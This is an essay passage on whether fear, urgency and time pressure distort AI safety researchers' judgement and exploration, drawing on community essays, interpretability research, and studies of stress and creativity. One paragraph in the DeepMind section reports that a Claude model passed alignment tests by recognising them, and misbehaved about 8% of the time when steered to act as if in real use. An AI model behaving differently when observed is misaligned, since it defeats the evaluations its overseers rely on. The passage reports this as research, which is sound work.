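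Salamon advises treating a message of the form "this is an emergency and you must do that" somewhat like a request for money. She would be particularly suspicious if the action uses up a person's health or savings to spread the message further. She notes that a problem is more likely to be real than to be both real and best solved by wearing yourself out in one particular way. She recommends examining such claims slowly and calmly, and checking a few of them afterwards if there was no time before acting. But she says that none of this makes any particular emergency false, and that there is no substitute for looking at the question itself.

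Calming messages can also spread for bad reasons. In his exchange with Salamon, Rob Bensinger complained about posts that link not worrying about extinction with words like "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing for the connection. After careful thought, he believed that AI would probably kill him and the people he loved, and he didn't see why he had to believe otherwise to live a relaxed life. He had suspected that her essay tended to do this, though he accepted that she might not have intended it. His complaint suggests applying her test to reassurance too, since people enjoy hearing it and pass it on whether or not it is true.

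### Trying hard at something that might do harm

Elias Schmied's 2026 argument applies even to people who feel no dread. It starts from the fact that people in AI safety often don't know whether they are helping. A badly designed law could make things worse, and a campaign could turn half the public against its cause. Research that makes models better behaved can also make them more useful, which may speed up the race to build stronger ones. People worried about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Valentine thinks CFAR's main contribution may have been helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

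Someone in this position needs to be able to notice when her work is doing harm. Schmied argues that the harder she pushes towards a goal, the more she bends the evidence to justify it, and the less able she is to step back and question it. Other things being equal, she should therefore try less hard.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters more in AI safety than in, say, malaria prevention. Suppose that every hour of work does either one unit of good or one unit of harm. An AI safety researcher is 51% likely to be helping (Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks the true balance is worse than 51 to 49), and a malaria worker is 90% likely to be. Both increase their week from 35 hours to 60, and the strain lowers each one's chance of helping by half a percentage point.

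| | Chance of helping | Expected good at 35 hours | Expected good at 60 hours, after the loss of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | 51% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Malaria worker | 90% | 28 | 47.4 |

The malaria worker does 69% more good by working longer, while the researcher does 14% less. If the researcher's chance of helping fell below 50%, every extra hour would add to the expected harm.

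Schmied's argument depends on how much judgement people lose by trying hard, but Schmied didn't estimate this. The post supports its key claim, that trying hard impairs judgement, with only a remark that the effect is well known in psychology. Schmied also allowed that the arguments for trying even harder might be stronger overall.

One reader found the argument obviously correct but thought "trying less hard" was the wrong name for the remedy, because examining your own plans is also hard work. This reader saw the danger as pushing ahead in a direction you have already fixed. Schmied also disliked the framing, but doubted that consciously trying to be objective could replace having some slack. Another reader agreed, and warned that people who strain to be objective may only become more certain that everyone else is irrational.

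Schmied also made the bolder claim that wanting and believing are hard to tell apart. This draws on active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats both as expectations about the world. One reader replied that beliefs are about what is already true and wants are about what isn't true yet, so believing you have something doesn't get it for you. The main argument doesn't depend on Schmied's bolder claim, because ordinary motivated reasoning is enough to distort beliefs.

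An observation Salamon had made in 2022 supports Schmied. She thought many people believed they ought to believe in various safety efforts but didn't really expect them to work. She also thought the case for worrying about the future was simpler and more obvious than the case for any particular plan. If she is right, people's confidence in their plans may be more distorted than their fear.

### Telling the explanations apart

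These accounts can all be true of the same person, but they differ on what would change her mind. For example, a researcher might expect doom within five years and be sure that her project will help. Then therapy relieves her fear, but she learns nothing new about AI. If Valentine is right about her, her estimate of the danger should fall. If it stays the same, fear probably wasn't keeping it high.

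If Taylor is right, therapy shouldn't change the date a researcher gives for AGI, but moving to a job where nobody cares about her answer should. People who have to raise money should also name earlier dates in public than they would bet on in private. The argument explains short timelines better than it explains predictions of doom. Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, but most executives have little to gain from telling investors that their product will kill everyone.

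If Salamon is right, the researcher could change her mind by reading a full set of forecasts instead of the ones her friends send her, even if she kept her job and stayed afraid. Her error would come from the selection of forecasts she had seen, which would mislead calm people as much as frightened ones.

If Schmied is right, a long holiday would make her less confident in her own project but might not change her timelines. She would also judge a colleague's project more accurately than her own. People who work very hard to build more powerful AI would overrate the benefits of their work in the same way, although few of them are motivated by doom.

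A commenter on Valentine's first post suggested giving two groups the same research problem, with one group in "doom mode" and the other sober, to see which made more progress. That would test whether dread harms research. Testing whether it also distorts beliefs would require asking both groups for forecasts and waiting to see whose were more accurate.

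## The case for curiosity and general ability

Pressure can do damage even when a researcher judges the danger of AI accurately, because they may stop thinking about anything that has no obvious bearing on it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has spent about ten years on the hardest parts of alignment, argues against doing this in *Please don't throw your mind away* (2023).

Much of the essay is an imaginary conversation between Benson-Tilsen and a newcomer to the field, of a kind he says he has often had. The newcomer plans to study machine learning, because people think it may soon lead to AGI and it seems learnable enough for the newcomer to help with a research project. Benson-Tilsen asks whether anything has seemed fun lately, and the newcomer describes a video of an octopus swirling about oddly. The newcomer wonders if the octopus is trying to look like a big coordinated army to frighten off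 predators, as early humans might have done by singing and dancing in unison. Benson-Tilsen suggests that it may be cleaning itself. The newcomer loves animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to learn machine learning.

That worries him. He often sees people respond to a sense of urgency, sometimes picked up from everyone around them, by urgently reading and studying mathematics, and losing their other interests. He has nothing against machine learning or hard study.

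### Three kinds of thinking

*Urgent fake thinking* looks like work on the problem, but the person doing it takes in little information, notices no contradictions and makes no predictions that could turn out wrong. Benson-Tilsen's example is answering familiar questions about AI with arguments learned from a blog post.

*Urgent real thinking* starts from how someone wants the world to go and works out how to get there. A researcher might ask what she would have to understand about language models to catch one lying, and then find out.

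*Playful thinking* needs no such purpose. The guesses about the octopus are one example. In another, Benson-Tilsen watches rainwater cross a street at four in the morning and tries to work out why it seems to flow in two directions at once. He also considers what a circle is. On a flat plane, it can be defined as a curve whose points are all the same distance from a centre, or as a closed curve that bends equally everywhere. He asks whether the two definitions still agree on other surfaces. They don't on a cylinder, where a loop around the middle bends equally everywhere (measured along the surface, it doesn't bend at all), but no point on the surface is equally far from every point on the loop.

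He claims that urgent thinking tends to become fake, and that even when it is real, it tends to crowd out play. He offers no data for either claim. The first claim is plausible because someone who feels that every hour counts will want signs of progress, and finishing another blog post feels like progress.

Newcomers may give up play without being told to. An experienced researcher may advise them to keep up other interests, but get excited only when they describe a plan for saving the world. Benson-Tilsen noticed a similar habit in himself. Whenever he felt energetic, he decided it was a good time to think hard about alignment, without asking what he would enjoy doing.

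### Why play might improve research

Benson-Tilsen's reasons apply most strongly to a field without settled methods. A student in an established science can learn from a supervisor which questions are worth asking, but a supervisor in alignment may not know.

He thinks play leaves people with questions nobody assigned them. He mentions the physicist Richard Feynman, who carried about a dozen problems in his head and so had something to connect each new idea to. Someone who has wondered why an octopus would bluff might notice something in a paper on deceptive AI that other readers miss. But it is much easier to make up connections like this one than to show that they are often useful.

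He also thinks a person's sense of what is interesting contains knowledge they can't put into words. A programmer can find code ugly before she knows what is wrong with it, and if she only works on what she can justify, she has to ignore that sense. The comparison has a weakness, because she has had years of fixing bugs to correct her taste in code. Nobody has yet aligned a superhuman AI, so a researcher's taste in alignment ideas has had much less correction.

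His other main reason is that play makes people's work less alike. People who start from the same goal and read the same posts tend to arrive at the same projects, but they find different things fun. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, exactly one works, and the experts' favourite has a 20% chance of being the right one. If ten researchers all follow the experts, there is a 20% chance that at least one of them is on the right approach, compared with 65% if each picks at random.

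The advantage disappears if the right approach needs a team. If it needs five people, the chance that enough researchers pick it at random is about 1 in 600, so following the experts is far better. A funder could also cover all ten approaches without relying on play, by assigning one researcher to each. But that only works for approaches someone has already thought of, and play may be most useful for finding new ones.

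The newcomer complains that this sounds inefficient. Benson-Tilsen replies that play helps even with a fixed list of things to learn. He likes to stare at a mathematical object until it looks strange, then alter it or ask why it has to be that way. He finds that he can then use the idea in more places than if he had only done the exercises. He adds that most people aren't working anywhere near their limit, so an hour of hard play needn't replace an hour of research.

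One alignment researcher said the essay matched their experience. For about six months after learning of GPT-3, an early large language model, they had followed their curiosity, and what they did for fun was largely what made them useful. They then spent most of two years working from duty, and thought their productivity and judgement had suffered. However, they had decided to devote their life to alignment at the start of the good six months, so a strong sense of purpose evidently hadn't stopped them from doing things for fun. The first months in a new subject are also often the most exciting, which may explain some of the difference.

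### Having fun in order to save the world

By the end of the conversation the newcomer is convinced, and promises to have more fun with mathematics to learn it more deeply. Benson-Tilsen is dismayed, because the newcomer has turned play into another task that has to be useful, and a person who keeps checking whether her fun is reducing the risk isn't having much fun. He points out that extinction risk is not the reason a six-year-old has fun.

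This is awkward for Benson-Tilsen, since he has just listed the benefits of play. He calls such arguments a "signpost" for people who justify everything by its effect on the risk. The arguments use terms those people accept, but he wants them to forget the arguments once they start playing. His most basic reason for play is that life is worse without it. Salamon describes the same problem in the comments on her essay about emergencies. She says it is hard to stop tying everything to a goal if you make stopping another goal. Benson-Tilsen suggests taking a long walk without electronics and looking at things until one of them seems odd or beautiful, though he admits that this may not happen.

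Some readers noticed that his examples of fun were mostly impressive ones, from mathematics and physics. One remembered enjoying bicycles as a child without wondering how the gears worked. He answered that he had meant playful thinking, which is narrower than fun. He would probably consider it sane to turn down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment was too urgent. He objects when people stop thinking about a question that fascinates them because they can't see how it helps. So a person could accept his argument and still give up a lot of leisure.

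### Salamon's two principles

Salamon reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people have reason to sacrifice in an emergency. Her first principle is that the answer depends on how much time they have. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favours, but this leaves them worse off later. Staying up all night may make sense for someone with five hours to deal with a problem, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping as usual.

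Her second principle is that it matters how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage can reasonably work long hours at a job that leaves her stupid, because she knows the money will save the house. If she didn't know what would save it, keeping her general abilities would be more likely to help than whatever she gave them up for. Salamon thinks this holds even when the problem is very important and time is short.

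In 2022 she wouldn't have been too surprised if the most dangerous period were two years away, or more than thirty. Her advice depended mainly on her belief that nobody accurately understood how to make AI safe. She wanted people to know science and engineering deeply, be able to trust each other's word, tell the truth when it was painful, and have practice finishing things together, such as films, buildings or software. Around 2008 she had hoped that people worried about AI would do many kinds of work like this while watching for clues. By 2022 funding had matched her highest hopes, but the work was less varied than she had wanted.

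An invented example illustrates the second principle. A student can either train for one plan, which will be worth 10 units if the plan is right and nothing if it is wrong, or build general capacities worth 2 units either way. If the plan has a chance *p* of being right, training for it is worth 10*p* on average, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 20%. If the best plan anybody has is 15% likely to be right, she should still build general capacities.

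The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of specialised training | Value of general capacities | Chance the plan must have of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 if right, 0 if wrong | 2 | 20% |
| Little time for general capacities to pay off | 10 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 10% |
| Specialised skills are some use for other plans | 10 if right, 1.5 if wrong | 2 | 6% |
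| A generalist can switch to the right plan later | 10 if right, 0 if wrong | 6 | 60% |

The newcomer who drops animal behaviour probably belongs in the third row. Machine learning is useful for many plans, and Salamon includes it in her list of general resources, though she worries that building it up could shorten the time before AI becomes powerful. So the newcomer may be a poor example of specialising too soon, and a student who spends two years mastering a single technique is a better one.

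The example also assumes that units from different people add up. If the right plan can't work until someone has done the specialised part, no number of generalists can replace a specialist, and somebody should specialise even when the odds are below 20%.

### An hour of Egyptology

A commenter called steven0461 asked Salamon to explain how an hour of Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction would be more useful than another hour of thinking about AI risk. Showing that the hobby has some benefit isn't enough, because the hour spent on AI has some too. The commenter thought Salamon should be making this argument and didn't understand why she wasn't.

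Yudkowsky's fan fiction gave the field the idea of heroic responsibility, but he wrote it to teach, which is closer to urgent real thinking than to a hobby. Another commenter, Yitz, gave a better example. Yitz keeps the Orthodox Jewish Sabbath and can't write or go online that day, yet often finds it the most productive of the week. On the latest one, Yitz had picked up a paperback at random and got from it the idea of a neglected problem that might be worth working on.

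Wide reading can therefore lead to useful ideas in AI safety, but we can't tell from one story how often it does. Suppose a good idea from outside the field saves 1,000 hours of ordinary AI safety work. Wide reading is then as useful as that work if it produces one such idea every 1,000 hours, or about once in three years at an hour a day. Nobody knows whether the real rate is ten times higher or a thousand times lower. The commenter was therefore right that Salamon hadn't shown that Egyptology is a better use of time.

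The objection is weaker when applied to the choices a researcher actually faces. At the end of a long week, she may be choosing between a book on Egypt and a technical paper she is too tired to follow. An hour on AI is worth what the commenter assumes only if she can use it well.

Salamon told Rob Bensinger that weighing tradeoffs is useful when you understand the situation well enough. That is a fair reason to distrust precise estimates of what an hour is worth, but that doubt applies to hobbies as well as to AI work. Benson-Tilsen objects to demanding a justification at all. He says a person who must justify everything by its consequences has to either invent a reason for what interests her or give it up. This is a good defence of how she spends her free time, but a funder paying for her working hours can still reasonably ask what they are for.

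Ben Pace thought people spend much of their free time seeing friends, texting and watching YouTube, which makes them happy but does little for their general capacities. If he is right, a researcher who cuts her hours to become more capable may spend most of the extra time the same way. She may need the rest, but that is a separate argument from the one for curiosity.

### Exploring without being curious

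*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, by Soares, argues that an AI could investigate surprises without being curious. It would have to notice surprises and study them until it understood them, but it could do so purely because knowledge helps it get what it wants. In the same way, an AI that wants to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of a truck without being afraid of death. Soares was replying to people who expect any intelligent machine to be curious and hope that it would keep humans around because we are interesting.

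People can do this too. Most of us have read a boring book because we needed to know what was in it. If a researcher can explore new questions purely to reduce the risk, then real thinking motivated by urgency can do much of what Benson-Tilsen wants from play.

An obvious reply is that nobody can calculate what a discovery is worth before making it. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of Soares and Yudkowsky's online supplement to their book, answers that an AI could learn from experience that odd things sometimes matter for reasons nobody could foresee, and adopt a policy for when to investigate them. It might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but investigate a discoloured patch of ground only when that took little effort. The supplement adds that human curiosity is far from ideal. People were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, and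 students are often bored by the true explanation, which is much more useful.

A research group could adopt such a policy by spending every Friday afternoon on results that nobody can explain. Its members wouldn't need to be curious to do this, but if they had fifty strange results and time for only two, they would probably choose the ones that interested them. The AI in the argument can choose better because it has learned from experience which surprises tend to matter. People have only partly learned this, so they still need something like taste. They would also have to keep to the policy, and a group that feels it is in an emergency is likely to cancel Friday afternoons first.

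A comment on Soares's post gives another reason why people may need play when an AI doesn't. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into its head, whereas a robot cat could start with a fully trained brain and adjust to its new body in minutes. New researchers are like the kitten. They can read what experienced colleagues have written but can't copy their judgement, so they have to develop their own by trying things. That is a good argument for letting them explore, but it doesn't show that they have to enjoy it.

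### Pleasant problems that don't matter

Curiosity can also keep people happily working on the wrong problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's team for studying the inner workings of AI models stopped trying to reverse-engineer them completely. The team considers curiosity powerful, but warns that researchers easily get absorbed in puzzles that are interesting but unimportant. It now aims to see within about two weeks whether an open-ended project is making progress. The researchers then look for an objective test of their findings, such as predicting how a change will affect a model's behaviour. If they can't find one, they usually move on.

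The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. They improved how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity, but they didn't know how much a better score mattered. They learned more from trying the method on specific tasks. For example, they had expected it to produce detectors that worked better on unfamiliar data, but it generally didn't.

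This isn't clearly a failure of curiosity, though. The team took up the method because it might have made much of their field easier, then spent months improving a number. A more playful group might have lost interest in the number sooner.

The team also describes a case where curiosity worked. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the existing alignment tests, but this was because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they altered the model's internal activity so that it behaved as if it were in real use. When they did, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Another project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they had a clear goal, so a strict two-week limit could have ended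 the project, but they eventually found a possible way to make models harder to manipulate.

Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because the group has excellent taste and sees new models before almost anyone else, when there is plenty to discover. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity freely, but suspects that too many already do, because they find that kind of work the most appealing. Benson-Tilsen worries that too few do. He and the team may be describing different people, and the same advice could be good for one group and bad for the other. The newcomers he describes arrive frightened about AI and give up what they enjoy, while many interpretability researchers probably joined the field because neural networks fascinated them.

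One reader of the DeepMind post replied that people can rarely predict how the greatest discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. But Newton also spent decades on alchemy, and any estimate of how often curiosity leads to useful discoveries has to count that work as well as his mechanics. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had helped to drive AI progress, and hesitated to encourage it even among safety researchers.

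Benson-Tilsen doesn't think interest is enough to guide alignment research either. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), he warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are searching where it is easy to see, though the answer is probably elsewhere. He tells beginners to propose complete designs for a safe AI and find out why each one must fail, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. In his view, play helps people become capable of this urgent real thinking but can't replace it.

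### When methods improve and time runs short

The case for play gets weaker as methods improve, but people disagree about how much they have improved. Google DeepMind's team thinks today's models show enough deception, test awareness and strange behaviour for researchers to measure real progress on them. Someone improving a lie detector will probably gain more from a month of specialised training than from a month studying octopuses. But in late 2025 Benson-Tilsen still thought nobody was remotely close to knowing how to solve alignment itself. If he is right, methods have matured for some problems, but the central one is as open as it was in 2023.

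Short timelines are a reason against work that is slow to produce results, including play, which Benson-Tilsen calls a long-term investment in understanding. Work that takes ten years to produce results won't help a researcher who expects crunch time in two. The DeepMind team wants results soon partly because it gives weight to the chance of AGI within two to five years. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because it thinks feedback speeds up research.

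With less time left, a plan can be worth specialising in at lower odds (second row of the table), but a wrong plan still doesn't help. A commenter on Salamon's essay compared this to programming with a wrong theory of the problem. Someone who writes a separate rule for every sum, starting with 5 + 8 = 13, will never finish a calculator, however fast she types. Salamon thought that, even with five years left, most people wouldn't reduce the risk by giving up their hobbies and deep interests.

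Benson-Tilsen thinks play makes people better at choosing questions and noticing when an answer looks wrong. Those skills could become more valuable as time runs out, if AI systems take over the well-defined experiments, as Cotra expects. But people who have neglected those skills until then may not have time to learn them.

Keeping some time for play also loses little. Suppose the newcomer spends 38 hours a week on machine learning and two on animal behaviour, and a plan that depends on machine learning has a 40% chance of being right. In the original example, full-time training is worth 4 units on average. Moving 5% of the time to general capacities reduces that to 3.9, so studying octopuses would need to add only another tenth of a unit to be worth keeping.

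## Does pressure narrow what researchers explore?

Benson-Tilsen thinks that people who feel every hour counts tend to drop questions with no obvious use. But someone who really has little time left should drop some of them, so a narrow field isn't enough to show that fear has damaged anyone's thinking.

### How much narrowing a deadline justifies

A hypothetical researcher works in rounds, each long enough to try one method. Her usual method produces 0.5 units of progress a round. A new method has a 30% chance of producing 1 unit every round and otherwise produces nothing. She can find out which by trying it for one round.

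Trying the new method lowers her expected output by 0.2 units in that round, because she gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.3. In every later round she gains 0.15 on average, because there is a 30% chance that the new method is better by 0.5. With *n* rounds left, including the trial, trying the method therefore changes her expected total by 0.15(*n* − 1) − 0.2. The trial would break even if its chance of success were 1/(*n* + 1).

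| Rounds left | Usual method only | Trying the new method first | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 | 9% |

With two rounds left, she should stick to what she knows, however calm she is. With three or more, she should try the new method. If she has ten rounds and is too anxious to consider anything unfamiliar, she loses 1.15 units on average, and this is the kind of damage that critics of urgency worry about. (If she has ten rounds but wrongly believes she has two, her mistake is about timelines.)

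The value of exploring depends on how many trials a researcher has left rather than how many months. If AI systems shorten a trial from six months to six weeks, a researcher can run eight trials in a year instead of two. So a researcher who expects crunch time in a year could still have good reason to try ideas that are unlikely to work.

A whole field also has more reason to explore than any one of its members. Suppose two researchers have two rounds left and share their results. If one tries the new method, together they produce 2.1 units on average, compared with 2.0 if neither does, because both can switch if it works. With 1,000 researchers, the benefit is far larger. Each may still prefer that someone else run the trial, since whoever runs it will probably produce nothing that round.

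Researchers with short timelines might explore less because they have less time, not because they feel more pressure. To separate the two explanations, we need to compare people who have the same amount of time but feel different amounts of pressure.

### The threat-rigidity thesis

The best-known theory of how pressure narrows thinking comes from management research. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that threats have similar effects on individuals, groups and organisations. People pay attention to fewer sources of information, and control passes to a few people near the top. Both changes push everyone towards the response they have practised most. In an AI safety group, the director might react to an alarming model release by cancelling the reading group, insisting on approving every project, and asking for more of the tests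 that staff already know how to run.

Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier research, including mid-century stress experiments, and collected no new data. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues didn't think rigidity was always bad, and complain that later writers treat it as if it were. A fire crew, for example, should do what it has practised. Rigidity is more dangerous when nobody has a response that works, and many alignment researchers think they are in that position.

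Later evidence from organisations is mixed. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a natural experiment to show that the threat of losing knowledge can make firms' research and development more rigid, but also found conditions in which firms stayed adaptable. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on the theory and suggested questions that could help refine it.

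Extinction meets the theory's definition of a threat, which Amabile and Conti (1999) give as an outside event or circumstance in which people expect harm to their vital interests. But they were studying a company that was cutting jobs. An employee who may be made redundant usually finds out within months, whereas some people in AI safety have expected disaster for fifteen years. Nobody knows whether people stay rigid under a threat that lasts so long or get used to it.

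### Fear, stress and creativity in experiments

Psychologists have tested individuals much more thoroughly. In a typical experiment, they put volunteers into a mood, perhaps by asking them to recall a frightening event, and then give them a few minutes to think of uses for a brick. They count the ideas, judge their originality, and count how many different kinds of use each volunteer thinks of, which they call cognitive flexibility. A volunteer who suggests building a wall, a house and a chimney scores lower for flexibility than one who suggests a wall, a doorstop and a drum.

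*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 results of this kind, including some from studies that only measured people's existing moods. Good moods went with slightly more creativity than neutral ones (a correlation of 0.15). A randomly chosen happy volunteer would do better than a randomly chosen neutral one about 58% of the time. Bad moods as a whole made no clear difference (−0.03), but fear and anxiety went with lower creativity, particularly lower flexibility. Sadness had no such association.

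These results fit Ngo's advice to replace fear with excitement better than they fit the advice to calm down. Energetic moods in which people were pursuing something they wanted helped most, and feeling relaxed helped much less. The results also suggest that someone who is sad about the state of the world may think as flexibly as anyone else. Guilt is harder to classify, because it makes some people frantic and others listless.

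Psychologists have found stress easier to vary in experiments than dread. Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian combined 76 experiments in *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (2010). Volunteers who expected mild evaluation of their work were more creative than those who expected none, but heavy evaluation made volunteers less creative. The less control volunteers had over their situation, the less creative they were. This last result is worrying for a field in which some people describe their work as an impossible mission.

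Huang and Yu (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Stress*, have since produced a newer analysis. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit of how much people's scores normally vary:

| Source of stress | Effect on creativity |
|---|---|
| All kinds together | −0.20 |
| Being judged by other people | −0.08 (not statistically significant) |
| Non-social stress, including time pressure and physical stress | −0.45 |

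The overall effect is small. A stressed volunteer picked at random would still outscore an unstressed one about 44% of the time. For non-social stress, the figure falls to about 37%. Huang and Yu also found that time pressure was the kind of stress that hurt adults most. Like Byron and her colleagues, they found that severe social pressure reduced creativity, but the benefit they found from mild pressure was too small to be sure of. Competition seemed to help adults and teenagers but harm children, so rivalry between research groups need not be harmful.

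Because of the arithmetic above, some of the −0.45 for time pressure could come from having less time rather than from damage done by feeling rushed. Volunteers with less time may think of fewer ideas simply because thinking takes time, and it may be sensible for them to stop at the obvious ones. Experiments on fear avoid this problem when the frightened and calm volunteers get the same number of minutes.

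A bigger difficulty is that thinking of uses for a brick is very different from choosing a research problem. The volunteers work alone for a few minutes on something they don't care about, and they can't sleep on it or ask a colleague. In a researcher's work, a small effect could add up over a hundred decisions, or disappear once the researcher has had a week to reconsider.

### Creative work under threat, at a price

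People can also be creative without being flexible. In *Hedonic tone and activation in the mood-creativity link*, De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad (2008) proposed that people can reach original ideas either by jumping between different kinds of idea or by persisting with one. A persistent volunteer might list twenty things to build with bricks, and the last few may be ones nobody else has thought of. A frightened researcher could also reach original ideas by working through every way a lie detector for language models might fail.

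In *Necessity is the mother of invention*, Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad (2012) report five experiments comparing people trying to avoid a bad outcome (avoidance motivation) with people trying to get a good one (approach motivation). The avoidance group could be just as creative, but only when creativity helped them reach their goal. They relied more on persistence, found the tasks harder, and felt more drained afterwards. Their creativity also suffered more when they had to hold something else in memory.

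This is the best experimental evidence for the defenders of urgency. A researcher who wants to avoid extinction has good reason to think new ideas will help, so by this account she will make the extra effort to find them. That effort is still likely to tire her, and she may be unable to make it when her attention is divided, for instance if she is managing three projects and checking the news between meetings.

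Deadlines seem to make this worse. *Time Pressure Undermines Performance More Under Avoidance Than Approach Motivation*, by Roskes, Elliot and colleagues, reports four further experiments in which time pressure harmed performance more when people were trying to avoid something than when they were trying to achieve something, even on tasks that suited the careful, persistent style of people trying to avoid something. The experiments found no evidence that stressful emotions were responsible. A simpler explanation is that people who compensate by working harder need time to do it. If so, learning to feel calmer might not help a researcher much unless she also changes what she is aiming for or gets more time.

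These experiments combine a threat with a deadline, as does the belief that AI will kill everyone within three years, so they are closer to the situation in AI safety than studies of fear or deadlines alone. But their deadlines lasted minutes, and a person who thinks she has three years can still spend an afternoon on a difficult idea.

### Time pressure at work

For *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees working on projects that needed new ideas at seven American companies. On the days when people felt the most extreme time pressure, they were 45% less likely to think creatively, and they were also less creative over the next two days. The researchers judged creative thinking from what people wrote about their day, which was a useful precaution because people often felt more creative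 when they were rushed.

Some people did think creatively under great pressure, and these exceptions are important for AI safety. They tended to believe the work was urgent for a good reason and to spend much of the day on one thing without interruption. They felt, in the study's phrase, "on a mission". Most people under pressure instead had days full of meetings and small crises, and felt as if they were on a treadmill.

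A researcher who believes in the danger from AI already has the sense of mission, but whether she has uninterrupted days depends on her manager. Salamon's critics and the former employee of the AI Security Institute both complained about management, so the mission may be a poor guide to what their days were like. The diary study also can't show that pressure caused the loss of creativity, because a project that is going badly gives people both more to do and fewer good ideas. Other studies of time pressure at work have found harm, benefit or no effect.

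### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third anyway. He would have lost his funding if it had produced nothing in time, but it worked, and he shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007.

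Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story because they suspect most scientists would have taken the advice. To find out whether different funding would make scientists bolder, they studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that funds people rather than projects. It usually appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. They can change direction whenever they like, and those who aren't renewed get two more years of funding. NIH grants typically last three to five years, fund a defined project, and are hard to renew after a failure.

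The researchers followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH funding. They removed people with no close match in the other group, which left 69 institute scientists and 348 prize-winners. They then compared how each group's work changed, giving more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the institute's scientists.

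After their appointment, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and almost twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. They worked on newer topics, and the keywords on their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier ones. A wider range of journals cited their work.

They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which the researchers see as a sign of riskier work. But they published more papers altogether, so the share that did this badly may hardly have changed. The shift in keywords is better evidence that they explored.

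The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. It also gave them a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more than scientists with NIH grants. Because the long terms, freedom and detailed feedback came as a package, nobody can say how much each contributed. The study still supports the claim that how scientists are funded can affect what they explore, even when they are equally distinguished at the start.

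The two groups did equally well for about three years, and the institute's scientists only pulled ahead after four or five. A funder who expects the critical period for AI safety to arrive in two years could therefore reasonably decide not to copy the institute. Experiments on language models are much faster than those on mice, so the delay might be shorter in AI safety, but no one has measured it.

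The study is also about fear of losing a grant rather than fear of extinction. That fear is common enough in AI safety, where many newcomers move between fellowships that last a few months. Suppose the researcher with three rounds left needs at least 1.5 units of results to win her next position. Her usual method gives her exactly that. The new method gives her more on average but has a 70% chance of falling short. If she wants a job, she will stick with her usual method, even if she is calm about AI and curious about the alternative.

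### Rushed science in the pandemic

COVID-19 put thousands of scientists into an emergency at the same time. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) compared 686 early clinical papers on the disease with 539 earlier papers from the same journals. The journals typically accepted the COVID-19 papers in 13 days, compared with 110 for the others, and the COVID-19 papers scored lower for quality of method. More than half of the COVID-19 papers were case series, which describe a group of patients with no comparison group.

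Some of that was reasonable, because in March 2020 a doctor who had treated thirty patients knew something that other doctors urgently needed to hear, and a careful trial would have taken months. Editors also lowered their standards, and people who had never studied anything like the disease wrote about it. The comparison therefore measures how hurry affects a whole system of research, and can't isolate the effect of fear on a scientist's judgement. It also measures the quality of the work rather than the range of ideas.

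Other researchers did excellent work in the same emergency. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and had shown by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Its organisers applied an established method, the randomised trial, to existing drugs. Companies produced mRNA vaccines within a year, using techniques that researchers had developed over decades when hardly anyone thought they were urgent.

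Both successes suggest that people can work well in a hurry when somebody has already found the right method. That is encouraging for AI safety if the field mostly needs to run good tests on existing models, but less so if it still has to find its equivalent of the randomised trial.

### Has AI safety narrowed?

Critics think that AI safety research is too concentrated. An article in Transformer reports that it gathers around a few small clusters, and gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided". But the article includes no count of topics.

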